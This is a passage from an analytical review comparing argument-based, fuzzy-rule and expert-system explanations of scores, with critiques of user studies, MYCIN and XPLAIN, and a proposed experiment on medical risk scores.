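The Italian edition had 2.8 million editors, so a result of 0.28 means that about 7,900 editors without the award rank above a typical award holder, while a result of 13.35 would mean that about 374,000 do.

With the first knowledge base, arguments are again the most consistent. The expert systems that average all surviving rules do as well, while those that keep only the largest group of rules give the poor results. With the second knowledge base, the results for arguments vary most. The worst ones come from versions that give each argument a strength. The author had set these strengths by comparing the nine statistics in pairs, so all arguments based on the same statistic had the same strength. Rizzo and Longo suggest that setting the strengths separately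 for each argument might have worked better.

The expert systems and grounded semantics without strengths both achieved perfect results, but left about half of the editors without a score. The measure excludes these editors, including any award holders among them, so a program that scored only one award holder and put that person first would also get a perfect 0.

Preferred semantics without strengths scored every editor and still ranked the award holders well. No expert system did both with this knowledge base. This is the clearest advantage for arguments in the three comparisons, but it complicates the claim about explainability. The version that handles conflicts best produces preferred extensions, which are much harder for a person to check than the grounded extension.

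Rizzo and Longo conclude that arguments were more robust whichever knowledge base or data set they used. In the second column of the table, however, the results for fuzzy rules varied less than those for arguments, so that column supports the conclusion only if one leaves out the versions with strengths.

### Rules extracted from data

In all these studies a person wrote the rules, but a program can learn them from past cases and then treat them as arguments. The 2024 system by Rizzo, Verda and colleagues and its 2025 extension by Longo, Berretta and colleagues both work this way. Such systems allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the rules fixed and change only how the program resolves conflicts between them.

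In one example from the 2025 study, Cohen's kappa rose from 0.85 to 0.99 after arguments resolved the conflicts between the same rules. Kappa measures agreement with the correct answers beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of correct answers and c is the share one would expect by chance. With three equally common classes, c is 1/3. A kappa of 0.85 then means that 90% of the answers are correct, and a kappa of 0.99 means that 99.3% are. In a thousand cases, the number of errors would fall from 100 to about 7.

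That is a large gain, but it can't be typical of all data. If the rules stay the same, arguments can change the answer only when rules conflict. If conflicts occur in 3% of cases, accuracy can rise by at most three percentage points, and by less if the ordinary procedure already resolves some of them correctly.

Someone considering the method should therefore first count how often the rules conflict and how often the existing procedure gets those cases wrong. This takes little work and gives an upper limit on the benefit before anyone builds a graph. The same limit explains why expert systems did about as well as arguments in the workload study, where few conflicting rules applied to any one student.

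A higher kappa also doesn't show whether people understand the answers better. It may even come from attacks that readers find hard to follow.

### Surrogates for neural networks

An argument graph can also serve as a surrogate model, a readable imitation of an opaque model. The main requirement is then fidelity to the original, so the surrogate should copy the original's mistakes even though this lowers its accuracy.

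Vilone and Longo (2025) compared argument graphs with decision trees as surrogates for neural networks and found the two highly comparable on eight metrics that do not involve people. This is a respectable result for arguments, since trees are well established and readable. However, these metrics give no reason to replace a tree with a graph, so any advantage would have to appear in how people use the two.

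Fidelity can mislead if a surrogate does not answer every case, so it needs a second figure, coverage, which is the share of cases the surrogate answers. A surrogate that answers half the cases and agrees with the network in 98% of those reproduces 49% of the network's outputs. Another that answers every case and agrees in 90% of them reproduces 90%, despite its lower fidelity.

Coverage is likely to matter more for arguments and fuzzy rules than for trees. A decision tree answers every case because each one follows a single path to the end. Grounded semantics can leave a conflict undecided, as it did for half of the Wikipedia editors, and fuzzy rules give no answer when none of them is true to any degree. A designer can add a default answer, but the explanation must then show that the program used the default instead of a rule.

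Vilone and Longo's comparison omits fuzzy rules, which can also act as surrogates. A fair comparison of all three methods would report fidelity and coverage for the same network and keep the surrogates similar in size, since a larger surrogate can usually imitate a network more closely.

### More rules and more attacks

The workload studies show how quickly a knowledge base can grow. The table counts the rules and attacks in the published lists. Each pair of rules that exclude each other counts as two attacks.

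| Knowledge base | Rules | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First, in both studies | 18 | 17 |
| Second, Longo and colleagues | 18 | 35 |
| Third, Longo and colleagues | 25 | 103 |
| Second, Rizzo and Longo | 67 | 49 |
| Third, Rizzo and Longo | 67 | 66 |

The number of attacks can grow much faster than the number of rules. There can be 306 attacks among 18 rules and 600 among 25. A fuzzy or expert system with the same exceptions has the same problem.

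A single student's score may still be easy to explain, because only a few rules apply at a time. Checking the whole knowledge base is harder, and even the smallest one differs between two studies. In Rizzo and Longo's version, a performance slightly below the middle of the scale suggests a workload slightly above the middle, but in Longo and colleagues' version it suggests a workload slightly below the middle. A performance rating of 45 therefore supports a workload of 55 in the first version and 45 in the second. The second version looks like the mistake, because its suggested workload falls, rises and falls again as performance improves.

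The third knowledge base of Longo and colleagues has a more serious problem. Two of its 25 rules are identical, and both conclude that workload is too high if effort and mental demand are high. An exception stops one from applying to people who performed well, but the other has no such exception. The program can therefore both accept and reject the same reason for a student who performed well.

Suppose such a student gives effort, mental demand and performance 19 out of 20, gives time pressure and frustration 10, and reports little physical demand. High performance cancels the rule about mental demand alone and one of the twins. The other twin survives, with a value of 18 (taking the top of the scale as 20, since the printed upper limit of 120 must be a misprint). The only other surviving rule concerns time pressure and has a value of 10.6. The score is

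(18 + 10.6) / 2 = 14.3

on the 20-point scale, or about 72 out of 100. Without the duplicate it would be 10.6, or 53 out of 100.

Another rule in this knowledge base is unclear. It links high frustration to a workload that is too low, whereas the first knowledge base has the opposite rule. The attacks do not show which is right. Two of the profiles for excessive workload attack the rule as if it meant low workload. But the list of mutual exclusions pairs it with two other rules for low workload, which it would not contradict if it meant that too.

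Readers can find such problems by reading the rules, whichever method uses them. But none of the accuracy measures would reveal these problems, because an average over hundreds of students hides a fault that affects only some of them. Grounded semantics would not reveal the duplicate rule either, because the program treats the two rules as unrelated points in the graph.

Software could help by searching for rules with the same conditions and conclusions. The merging step that Rizzo and Longo use for their more compact graphs (xADGs) is similar, but it would miss this pair because it merges two arguments only if they have the same attackers. These two have different attackers because an attack was mistakenly left out.

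## Testing explanations on people

Vilone and Longo's 2022 experiment comes closest to testing the claim. One group used an argument-based representation and another used a decision tree, and the groups' questionnaire scores were statistically similar. In Vilone and Longo's later comparison without participants, arguments and trees also performed about equally.

The experiment found no advantage for arguments, though matching a format as readable as a decision tree is a good result. The comparison is closer to one with an expert system than to one with fuzzy rules, because each path through a tree is an if-then rule with sharp cut-offs. But the rules in a tree never conflict, so arguments might still do better than an expert system with many exceptions.

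"Statistically similar" means that the difference could be due to chance, not that the two representations were equally explainable. Suppose two groups of 20 people rate explanations from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and one group's average is 2 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +11. That range includes no difference, but also a clear advantage for either representation. To show that the two are equally explainable, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be unimportant, and then rule out anything larger. With a limit of 5 points, they would need about 155 people per group for an 80% chance of success, even if the explanations were equal.

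A questionnaire also has to measure the right thing. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (2023) describes a questionnaire that its developers tried out in a pilot study and then refined. They used factor analysis to see which questions people tend to answer alike, and Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistent the answers are. If k questions have equal variances and an average correlation of r, then

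alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Eight questions with an average correlation of 0.54 have a high alpha of 0.90. The developers checked the questionnaire's validity by comparing the answers with a set of quantitative metrics, and concluded that it was valid and reliable.

A high alpha shows that the questions measure the same thing, but they could all be measuring a pleasant feeling of having understood. Agreement with metrics doesn't rule this out, because the metrics don't measure understanding either. A better check is whether people who give high ratings also do well on a task that requires understanding.

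### Ratings and performance

In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues asked healthy Dutch volunteers to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and that a program advised them on their insulin dose. One group saw rules, for instance that the program recommended a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have recommended a normal dose above 30 degrees. Another group saw similar past situations, and a control group saw no explanation. The published statistics correspond to 45 people in each of two experiments, or 15 per group.

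In the first experiment, the rules helped people identify the factor that had decided the advice, but did not significantly help them predict the advice in new situations. People who saw rules still reported a better understanding of the program than the control group did. Answers to the eight questions about understanding were very consistent with one another (alpha = 0.90), but had almost no correlation with success at prediction (−0.007).

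In the second experiment, the program's advice was right only two-thirds of the time. Both kinds of explanation made people follow it more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. The evidence that rules persuaded people is weaker than the evidence for examples, because the difference between rules and no explanation was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only after the researchers had excluded one person who seldom followed the advice. With 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in decisions, since a difference had to be about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected.

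Several participants said they wanted to know why a rule held. An argument graph built from the same rules could show which exception had defeated a rule about temperature, but not why temperature affects the dose.

People can rate one kind of explanation as more usable than another even though it helps them less. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) describes an experiment in which people predicted what a car would do. They rated text explanations as significantly more usable than decision trees or programs, although the text was less useful for making accurate predictions. The best format also depended on people's experience with computer science. Those with little experience made relatively better predictions with a modified version of the text than with a tree or a program.

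This matters for Rizzo and Longo's claim because they base it largely on the fact that arguments are written in an expert's own words. People might rate such an explanation highly because it is pleasant to read, whether or not it helps them understand the score.

Layout alone can affect how well people understand a model. In a 2011 experiment, Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, decision trees and rules. People answered questions about a model more accurately, quickly and confidently when it was presented as a table. Since the same if-then rules can be written in any of these formats, an argument graph could do better than a list of fuzzy rules just because it is a diagram.

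### Looking for a fuzzy system's mistakes

Fernández, Gámez and colleagues (2024), in *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*, tested whether people can tell when a fuzzy system is wrong. The 26 participants were specialists in fuzzy systems, most with a doctorate. A fuzzy decision tree had classified beers into eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength, and each specialist judged four of its answers.

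Everyone saw a short description of each style and a diagram of the tree with the degrees of truth for that beer. Half of the specialists also read a plain explanation, for example that a beer is a stout because it has a brown or black colour and a low or standard strength. The others read a longer version that added what is usual and unusual for the style, for example that a stout does not usually have a low strength. The table shows how many of the 13 people in each group judged the tree's answer correctly and did not say they were in doubt.

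| The tree's answer | Plain explanation | Longer explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right, by a large margin | 13 | 12 |
| Right, by a small margin | 7 | 8 |
| Wrong, by a large margin | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, by a small margin | 1 | 3 |

Fernández and colleagues conclude that the longer explanation helps people detect errors, but the numbers are too small to support this. Across the two wrong answers, people made five correct judgments with the longer explanation and two with the shorter one. If the explanations made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 42% of the time, even counting every judgment as independent. Fernández and colleagues report no significance test.

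Sixteen of the 26 specialists accepted each wrong answer, even though they understood fuzzy logic and could see the calculation. This was probably because the beers resembled the style that the tree chose. If so, the explanation was faithful and sensible, and only information from outside the tree could have shown that the style was wrong. About 65% of the specialists still agreed that the information they were shown was useful for the task.

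An argument graph could mislead its readers in the same way, so this is not evidence that arguments explain decisions better. It shows that a fair comparison needs wrong scores as well as right ones, because a person who trusts the program blindly will appear to understand it perfectly if every score is right.

### Doctors' views of arguments

Doctors have little time for experiments, so studies with them tend to be small. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, by Liedeker and colleagues, involved eight physicians from the epilepsy departments of two hospitals. The physicians read reports on ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting and a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has a psychological cause.

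The doctors first gave their own diagnosis. They then rated three arguments for the correct one, which a program had written by filling in templates:

- **Attribution:** because of two features, the patient most likely has this diagnosis.
- **Counterfactual:** if two features had been different, the patient would most likely have another diagnosis.
- **Exclusion:** because of two features, another diagnosis is unlikely.

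The counterfactual and exclusion arguments were longer because they did this for both of the other diagnoses. The doctors rated the attribution arguments, on a scale from 1 to 5, as by far the most comprehensible and also the most plausible. They considered all three types rather incomplete, although they rated attribution somewhat better. When asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague, most gave every type a low rating.

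The plausibility ratings are hard to interpret because some of the attribution arguments did not give the program's main reasons. The program used a Bayesian network to predict the diagnosis and a method called LIME to find the two features that most influenced the prediction. LIME makes small changes to the input and measures how the prediction changes. If medical experts had not listed one of the two features as relevant to the diagnosis, Liedeker and colleagues replaced it with a less influential feature that was on the list.

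Editing the arguments made them more plausible but less faithful to the network's reasoning. Suppose the network diagnosed epilepsy mainly from an unrelated feature. That would give a doctor reason to distrust the diagnosis, but the edited argument would cite a textbook symptom instead. The ratings therefore show what doctors think of the edited arguments, not of the network's actual reasons.

In interviews, the doctors said they were not told how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was. They also disliked seeing the same three types of argument for every patient, however simple or ambiguous the case. When they wrote explanations themselves, they often called the case typical of the diagnosis or ruled out the alternatives. Yet they gave poor ratings to the program's arguments that ruled out alternatives, so the form of these arguments was probably not the main problem.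 Liedeker and colleagues think the arguments were not specific enough to the patient.

In eight of the ten cases, all eight doctors gave the correct diagnosis before seeing any arguments, so the study could not show whether arguments help doctors make better diagnoses. It also did not test argumentation in Rizzo and Longo's sense, because the program did not use attacks or a semantics to reach its prediction. Liedeker and colleagues cite an earlier study by Grando and colleagues of a system that did use argumentation. Clinicians in that study sometimes preferred fewer explanations and sometimes preferred text to diagrams.

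### Whether people accept the same arguments as the program

If people naturally judge arguments the way a semantics does, they should need little help following an argument-based score. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this since 2010, mostly with everyday examples.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, studied how people's confidence in an argument changes when a reply defeats its counterargument. In one example, the original argument is that Mary does not limit her phone use, so she has a large phone bill. The counterargument is that Mary has a speech disorder, so she does limit her phone use. The reply is that Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder. People regained some, but not all, of their confidence in the original argument after such a reply.

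Grounded semantics accepts Mary's large phone bill completely, so people agree that reinstatement makes an argument more acceptable, but not that it restores the argument fully. Numerical strengths fit this result better. The categoriser, for example, gives a reinstated argument like this one a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. The difference hardly matters for the 60-year-old woman, whose score would rise from 52.8 to 52.9 if the average counted her reinstated body-mass argument at only 0.67 of its normal weight.

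The second experiment is more of a problem for Rizzo and Longo. It starts with the argument that Cody cannot escape by flying because he does not fly. The attacking argument is that Cody is a bird, so he flies. One reply to the attack is that Cody is a rabbit, and another is that he is a cat. These replies contradict each other, but either would mean that Cody is not a bird.

Grounded semantics accepts none of these four arguments because all of them have attackers. Preferred semantics has two extensions, one with the rabbit and one with the cat, and both include the conclusion that Cody cannot escape by flying. People's confidence in that conclusion recovered about as much as in the simpler examples. Rahwan and colleagues count this in favour of preferred semantics. Grounded semantics is the easiest for a person to calculate but gives a less natural answer here, so a designer may have to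 choose between steps that are easy to follow and a result that people expect.

A larger experiment casts doubt on whether people reinstate arguments at all. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) showed 1,048 British and American adults three arguments each. In one version, A is that it will not rain today, B is the reply that the clouds show it will, and C is the reply to B that these clouds are cumulus, which do not produce rain. Some people also saw a graph of which arguments attacked which. Everyone rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 5.

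Both Dung's semantics and the categoriser rank A above B because C has defeated or weakened B. Only 10% to 17% of people, depending on the group, rated C at least as high as A, and A above B. People who saw the rain example without a graph gave average ratings of 2.3 for A, 3.2 for B and 4.1 for C.

These results are compatible with those of Rahwan and colleagues, who looked at how the rating of one argument changed as others appeared, because confidence in A can partly recover and still remain below confidence in B. Petrović and colleagues also point out that A, unlike B and C, gave no reason, so people may simply have preferred arguments with more content. The woman's body-mass argument does give a reason, her reading of 26.68, but her doctor might still feel that the waist-to-hip ratio is better evidence and be surprised that the program used the body mass index.

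People also bring in knowledge that is not in the graph. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) gave 161 people a short text in which two speakers disagreed. The basic versions included a reason to trust the second speaker more, so the semantics accepted that speaker's position. The extended versions added an argument that challenged this, and the semantics accepted neither position. The table shows how many people agreed with the semantics.

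| Topic | Basic version: the second speaker is right | Extended version: impossible to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Political debate | 63% | 68% |
| Buying a used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romantic relationship | 69% | 16% |

Overall, 62% of people agreed with the semantics in the basic versions and 48% in the extended ones. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren describe both results as majorities, but the 48% is only the largest of three groups.

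The weather and used-car texts had the same logical structure. In the basic versions, 45% of people said they could not decide about the weather and 32% about the car. One person explained that "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." This sensible reason was not among the arguments the semantics evaluated. A clinician reading the woman's graph would also know things about cholesterol or insulin that the rules leave out. Disagreement with the program could mean that the clinician has misunderstood the graph, or that the graph lacks an argument.

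### What a graph changes

Drawing the attacks between arguments can bring people's judgments closer to the theory. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) asked 98 master's students in Belgrade to rate 16 sets of arguments. The students had no training in computer science or argumentation, so they first worked through a short tutorial on arguments and attacks. About half then saw a graph beside each text. The table shows how often the students' ratings followed four of the principles in the study.

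| Principle | What it requires | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding unrelated arguments does not change the ranking of the others | 73% | 89% |
| Anonymity between tasks | Two debates with the same pattern of attacks get the same ranking | 25% | 64% |
| Void precedence | An argument that nothing attacks is stronger than an attacked one | 47% | 73% |
| Maximality | An argument that nothing attacks has the greatest possible strength | 39% | 57% |

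The graph group did better on all 44 items in the analysis. This is the best evidence that an argument graph helps people reason as the program does. But two years later, Petrović and colleagues tested ten times as many people and found no benefit from a graph. Their participants had no tutorial and spent less than two minutes on the whole study, so the graph may help only readers who have learned what the arrows mean. Even after the Belgrade tutorial, about a quarter of the students chose the wrong graph when asked to match one of three graphs to a text.

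Polberg and Hunter write in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* that researchers often take for granted that people recognize every relation between arguments. This assumption is relevant to anyone who expects clinicians to draw or correct attacks themselves.

Following the principles is not always desirable. In one of the texts about tennis, two people disagree about how many sets a player should have to win, and someone else says that young players deserve more money. Nothing attacks this last remark, so void precedence makes it stronger than both positions on the number of sets, and maximality makes it as strong as possible. Vesic and colleagues acknowledge that maximality may be too demanding, because people can doubt an argument that nobody has attacked. They suggest giving arguments different initial weights, as the starting scores in a quantitative bipolar argumentation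 framework do.

Anonymity has a similar drawback. It requires people to ignore what the arguments are about and look only at the attacks. A doctor who did this would predict the program's behaviour well, but might not notice that the rule about lymphocytes contradicts the clinician's notes. A graph could therefore improve a reader's predictions while making the reader worse at finding medical errors. An experiment that measured only predictions would show only the improvement.

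### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have presented arguments, fuzzy rules and expert-system rules for the same score to the same people or to comparable groups. The mortality rules would suit such an experiment once someone corrected the two wrong labels in the published list of attacks.

One program would be an expert system, another would use arguments with grounded semantics, and the third would use fuzzy rules. The third would combine its rules with a weighted average, because a centroid would put it at an avoidable disadvantage.

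Each method would appear both as a list of plain sentences and as a diagram, so that presentation alone could not give one an advantage. All three diagrams could show exceptions as arrows, since expert systems and fuzzy systems have exceptions too.

After equally long tutorials, participants would answer questions about patients such as the 60-year-old woman. The table gives some examples, assuming no other rule becomes active.

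| Change in her readings | Expert system | Arguments | Fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 52.8 | 58.8 |
| Cholesterol falls to 6.18 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 52.2 |
| Insulin rises above 12.26 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Waist-to-hip ratio falls below 0.8 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |

Participants would only have to say whether the score rises, falls or stays the same, because asking for exact numbers would mainly test their arithmetic. The cholesterol question has the same answer under every method, so it would make a good warm-up.

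The three methods differ most on the waist-to-hip question. If the ratio falls, the expert system's score drops slightly because the waist-to-hip rule no longer cancels the body-mass rule. The argument-based score stays the same because the program had already reinstated the body-mass argument. The fuzzy-rule score rises because a low value drops out of the average. If arguments make conflicts easier to understand, people should do better with them on questions like this.

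Most patients should have few conflicts, as in real use, but some should have chains of two or three attacks. An advantage that appeared only for long chains would matter mainly to hospitals with many interacting rules.

Participants would also look for errors the researchers had planted in the rules, such as an attack on the wrong argument or a cut-off in the wrong place. For some other patients, a planted error would make the score clearly wrong, and participants would decide whether to rely on that score. The share of wrong scores they accepted would show how often each type of explanation persuades people when it should not. A group that saw no explanations would provide a baseline. Participants would rate clarity last, so that researchers could check whether the ratings match performance.

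About 200 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. Testing three methods in two formats, plus the baseline, would require seven groups, or about 1,400 people. Recruiting that many online is feasible, since Petrović and colleagues recruited more than a thousand, but each person would need much longer than two minutes.

Each doctor could use all three methods, with different patients and in random order, since it would not be feasible to give each doctor only one. About 35 doctors would then be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, if doctors' results with any two methods had a correlation of 0.5. The doctors would learn the rules as they went along, so the researchers should also compare the results for the method that each doctor used first. Online volunteers could show which calculation is easiest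 to follow, but finding medical errors requires people who know that a low percentage of lymphocytes is the warning sign.

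## Justifying the number to the person it affects

A patient who asks "Why 52.8?" may want to know how the program reached that number, or why she should accept it. A trace lists the steps of the calculation, while a justification gives reasons for them. The builders of medical expert systems encountered this difference in the 1970s and early 1980s, when doctors and students began to question their programs.

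*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a research review, describes Teach and Shortliffe's 1981 survey of 146 physicians about such programs. The physicians strongly wanted the programs to explain their advice but did not require the advice to be perfectly accurate.

### MYCIN's rules and the reasons behind them

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe two commands for questioning it. When MYCIN asked for a fact, the user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the fact and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again moved up to the next goal. HOW worked in the other direction and showed how the program had reached a conclusion.

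In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. When the user asks WHY, it answers that this will help identify the type of organism. It has already established three other facts about the organism, and if the infection did not start in hospital, a rule gives a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. The user then asks HOW MYCIN established one of the three facts, and it cites another rule, also with a certainty of 0.8. For another of the facts, it answers that the user supplied it.

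These answers are accurate, but they do not explain why the certainty is 0.8 and not 0.6. In an early conference paper, *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems*, Elsaesser noted that most expert systems did not explain how a rule changed the certainty of a conclusion. MYCIN's certainties often had no simple explanation. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey found that the certainties in rules about causes generally mixed probability with costs and benefits. A high number could mean that a diagnosis was likely, or that missing it would be dangerous.

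Clancey found larger gaps when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule left out all of the reasoning behind it:

1. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth.
2. This permanently discolours the teeth.
3. People do not want discoloured teeth.

MYCIN could apply the rule correctly without the reasons behind it, so nobody had included them in the program. A student who knew only the rule could not judge whether to break it, for instance if a child would die without the drug.

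Clancey reports that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or answered so slowly that they clearly did not reason that way in practice. A justification also has no natural stopping point, since someone could go on to ask how the drug binds to bone, which leads into chemistry. Clancey thought that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand, such as not wanting black teeth.

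A satisfying explanation can still be false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but in 1983 Clancey considered it a useful memory aid. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that justifications record why someone wrote a rule, which helps others to interpret and improve it, but do not prove the rule correct.

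### Swartout's XPLAIN

Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to use it and say aloud any questions they had. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, and it could answer by translating its code into English. But it could not answer those who asked why it recommended reducing a dose.

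Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives an example of such a translation. If a patient has too much calcium in the blood, the program reports that it sets "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75". It does not mention that calcium and digitalis can both disturb the heartbeat. Swartout compares this to a cake recipe, which people can follow successfully without knowing what the baking powder does.

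Swartout's solution, which *XPLAIN* (1983) describes more fully, was to have a computer write the advisory program and record its reasons. XPLAIN starts with a general goal, such as giving digitalis safely, and breaks it down into smaller steps. It uses medical facts, such as that low potassium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes its harmful effects worse. When a doctor asks why the program needs a potassium reading, XPLAIN finds the principle and the facts behind that step and turns them into a short paragraph.

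This justification explains why low potassium calls for less digitalis, but not how much less. The individual rules also don't determine what to do for a patient with both low potassium and high calcium. Swartout points out that one reduction might cover both problems, or the program might have to make two. In this case it has to make two. If each reduction multiplied the dose by 0.75, the patient would get 56% of the normal dose instead of 75%. Choosing between one reduction and two is a medical question, much like deciding how to combine arguments about a patient's risk.

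### Which explanations convinced auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems*, tested three kinds of explanation on 20 practising auditors:

- **Trace:** the steps that led to a conclusion.
- **Justification:** the reasons or causes behind each step.
- **Strategy:** the overall plan that determined how the system used its knowledge.

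*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes a study of auditors who all had more than six years' experience. The researchers wrote six conclusions about a fictional medical products company to look like an expert system's output. The auditors rated how strongly they believed each conclusion, saw an explanation, and rated their belief again. They spent more time on traces and justifications than on strategy explanations. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' beliefs the most.

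Ye and Johnson measured persuasion, so the result does not show that justifications helped the auditors tell good conclusions from bad ones. Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where people make important judgments that are hard to check. That is a reason for caution, because a convincing but mistaken justification would do the most harm in those fields.

Two other experiments fit this pattern. In *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation involving 260 students, those who saw justifications rated the system higher, even on ease of use, which the justifications had not changed. *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, 2006) tested a working system on 64 senior and 82 junior insolvency professionals. They were more likely to follow its advice when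 explanations were available, but that doesn't show they were right to follow it.

### The conventions behind 52.8

Rizzo and Longo's argument-based system can produce a complete trace of the 60-year-old woman's score and give some reasons for it. Her cholesterol argument supports extremely high risk because her reading is above 6.19, and the program ignores her waist-to-hip ratio because her insulin is low. Like MYCIN's rules, these reasons leave out the deeper medical explanation, which remains in the clinician's notes or head.

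But the graph contains no reason for giving high risk a value of 75 or for taking the mean of the accepted arguments. The table shows the results when the designer keeps the same nine arguments and changes only these conventions.

| Convention | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean, with levels worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 | 52.8 |
| Median of the same values | 50.0 |
| Mean, with the cholesterol argument counted twice | 57.5 |
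| Mean, with levels worth 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 | 41.1 |

The clinician's rules fit all four scores equally well. If we keep only the order of the risk levels, with no risk at 0 and extremely high risk at 100, the mean could be anywhere between 22 and 89. The arguments therefore justify the claim that the patient has several serious risk factors and some reassuring readings, but not the number 52.8. Longo and colleagues say that argumentation can support justifiability, which is true of the risk levels but much less true of the score.

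Defuzzification has the same problem in a more extreme form. The mean of maxima gave this woman 56.25, and the centroid with Zadeh's logic gave her 54.12. Two other textbook methods take the smallest and the largest point where the fuzzy shape is highest, which would give her 0 and 100. Those two results are medically absurd, but medical knowledge gives no basis for choosing between 54.12 and 56.25. An expert system that ends with an average depends on the same conventions as the arguments.

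### Arguing for a convention or testing it

A defender of the argument-based system can reply that people can argue about conventions too. For example, a good argument against using the median is that the woman's would still be 50 if she did not have hypertension, even after the program reinstated the argument about her age. A doctor would hardly accept a risk score that ignores severe hypertension. There is also an argument against counting cholesterol twice, since total cholesterol includes HDL cholesterol, which already has its own argument.

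This is a fair reply, and a designer could add such arguments to the system's documentation. But they rule out bad conventions without identifying a good one. The objection about hypertension doesn't apply to the mean, but another one does, because the mean lets a slightly raised HbA1c lower the score. No argument of this kind could show that high risk should count as 75 rather than 70.

Calibration is more promising. A hospital could score many past patients, group them by score, and count how many in each group died within five years. If 100 out of 1,000 patients with scores between 50 and 55 had died, the program could report a risk of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 12%. A patient could then understand the number without knowing the values of risk levels.

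The hospital data behind the woman's case include too few patients for this. Dividing 93 patients into nine groups would put about ten in each. If one of the ten had died, the estimate would again be 10%, but the interval would run from less than 1% to about 45%.

Calibration also does not favour arguments over the other methods, because one can calibrate a fuzzy score or a neural network's output in the same way. A calibrated risk can still mislead because it describes patients who received the treatment of the time, as the case of pneumonia patients with asthma showed. The best justification for a score would combine outcomes, which support the number, with medical reasons, which help a doctor judge whether those outcomes apply to this patient.

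### Challenging the score

Arguments may be more useful to someone who disagrees with a score. Leofante and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation* that people should be able to contest a program's output as well as receive an explanation of it. The program would explain its reasoning step by step, assess the person's objections, and revise its reasoning if an objection succeeded. They consider argumentation well suited to this because it already represents objections and replies. Their position paper does not test the proposal on users.

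The next table shows how four objections to the woman's score would change it. The fuzzy system takes a weighted average of its rules.

| Objection | Arguments | Expert system | Fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| Her cholesterol is really 5.9 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
| The laboratory mishandled her insulin sample, so the low reading is unreliable | 50.0 | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| Extremely high risk should be worth 90, not 100 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
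| She exercises daily, which points to no risk | 47.5 | 47.2 | 51.1 |

All three methods can handle most of these objections, but the insulin objection is different because it challenges an exception. In the argument-based system, the doctor can add it as an attack on "low insulin", which restores the waist-to-hip argument without anyone editing the original rules. The expert system has no exceptions to exceptions, so its score stays at 53.1 until someone corrects the reading or deletes the exception, after which it also gives 50.0. In the fuzzy system, the exception never affected her score, so accepting the objection doesn't change it.

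This gives arguments a practical advantage, which grows as the chain of objections gets longer. A graph can also record who objected to what and why an objection failed. But the program cannot determine whether an objection is true. Someone has to check with the laboratory, or decide whether daily exercise belongs in the rules.

The objections also differ in whom they affect. Correcting a cholesterol reading changes one patient's score, whereas changing the number assigned to "extremely high risk" changes the scores of everyone with an accepted argument at that level. A hospital therefore could not reasonably let a single patient change that number. A patient can calculate that lowering it from 100 to 87 would bring her score just below 50, but her wish for a lower score does not justify the change.

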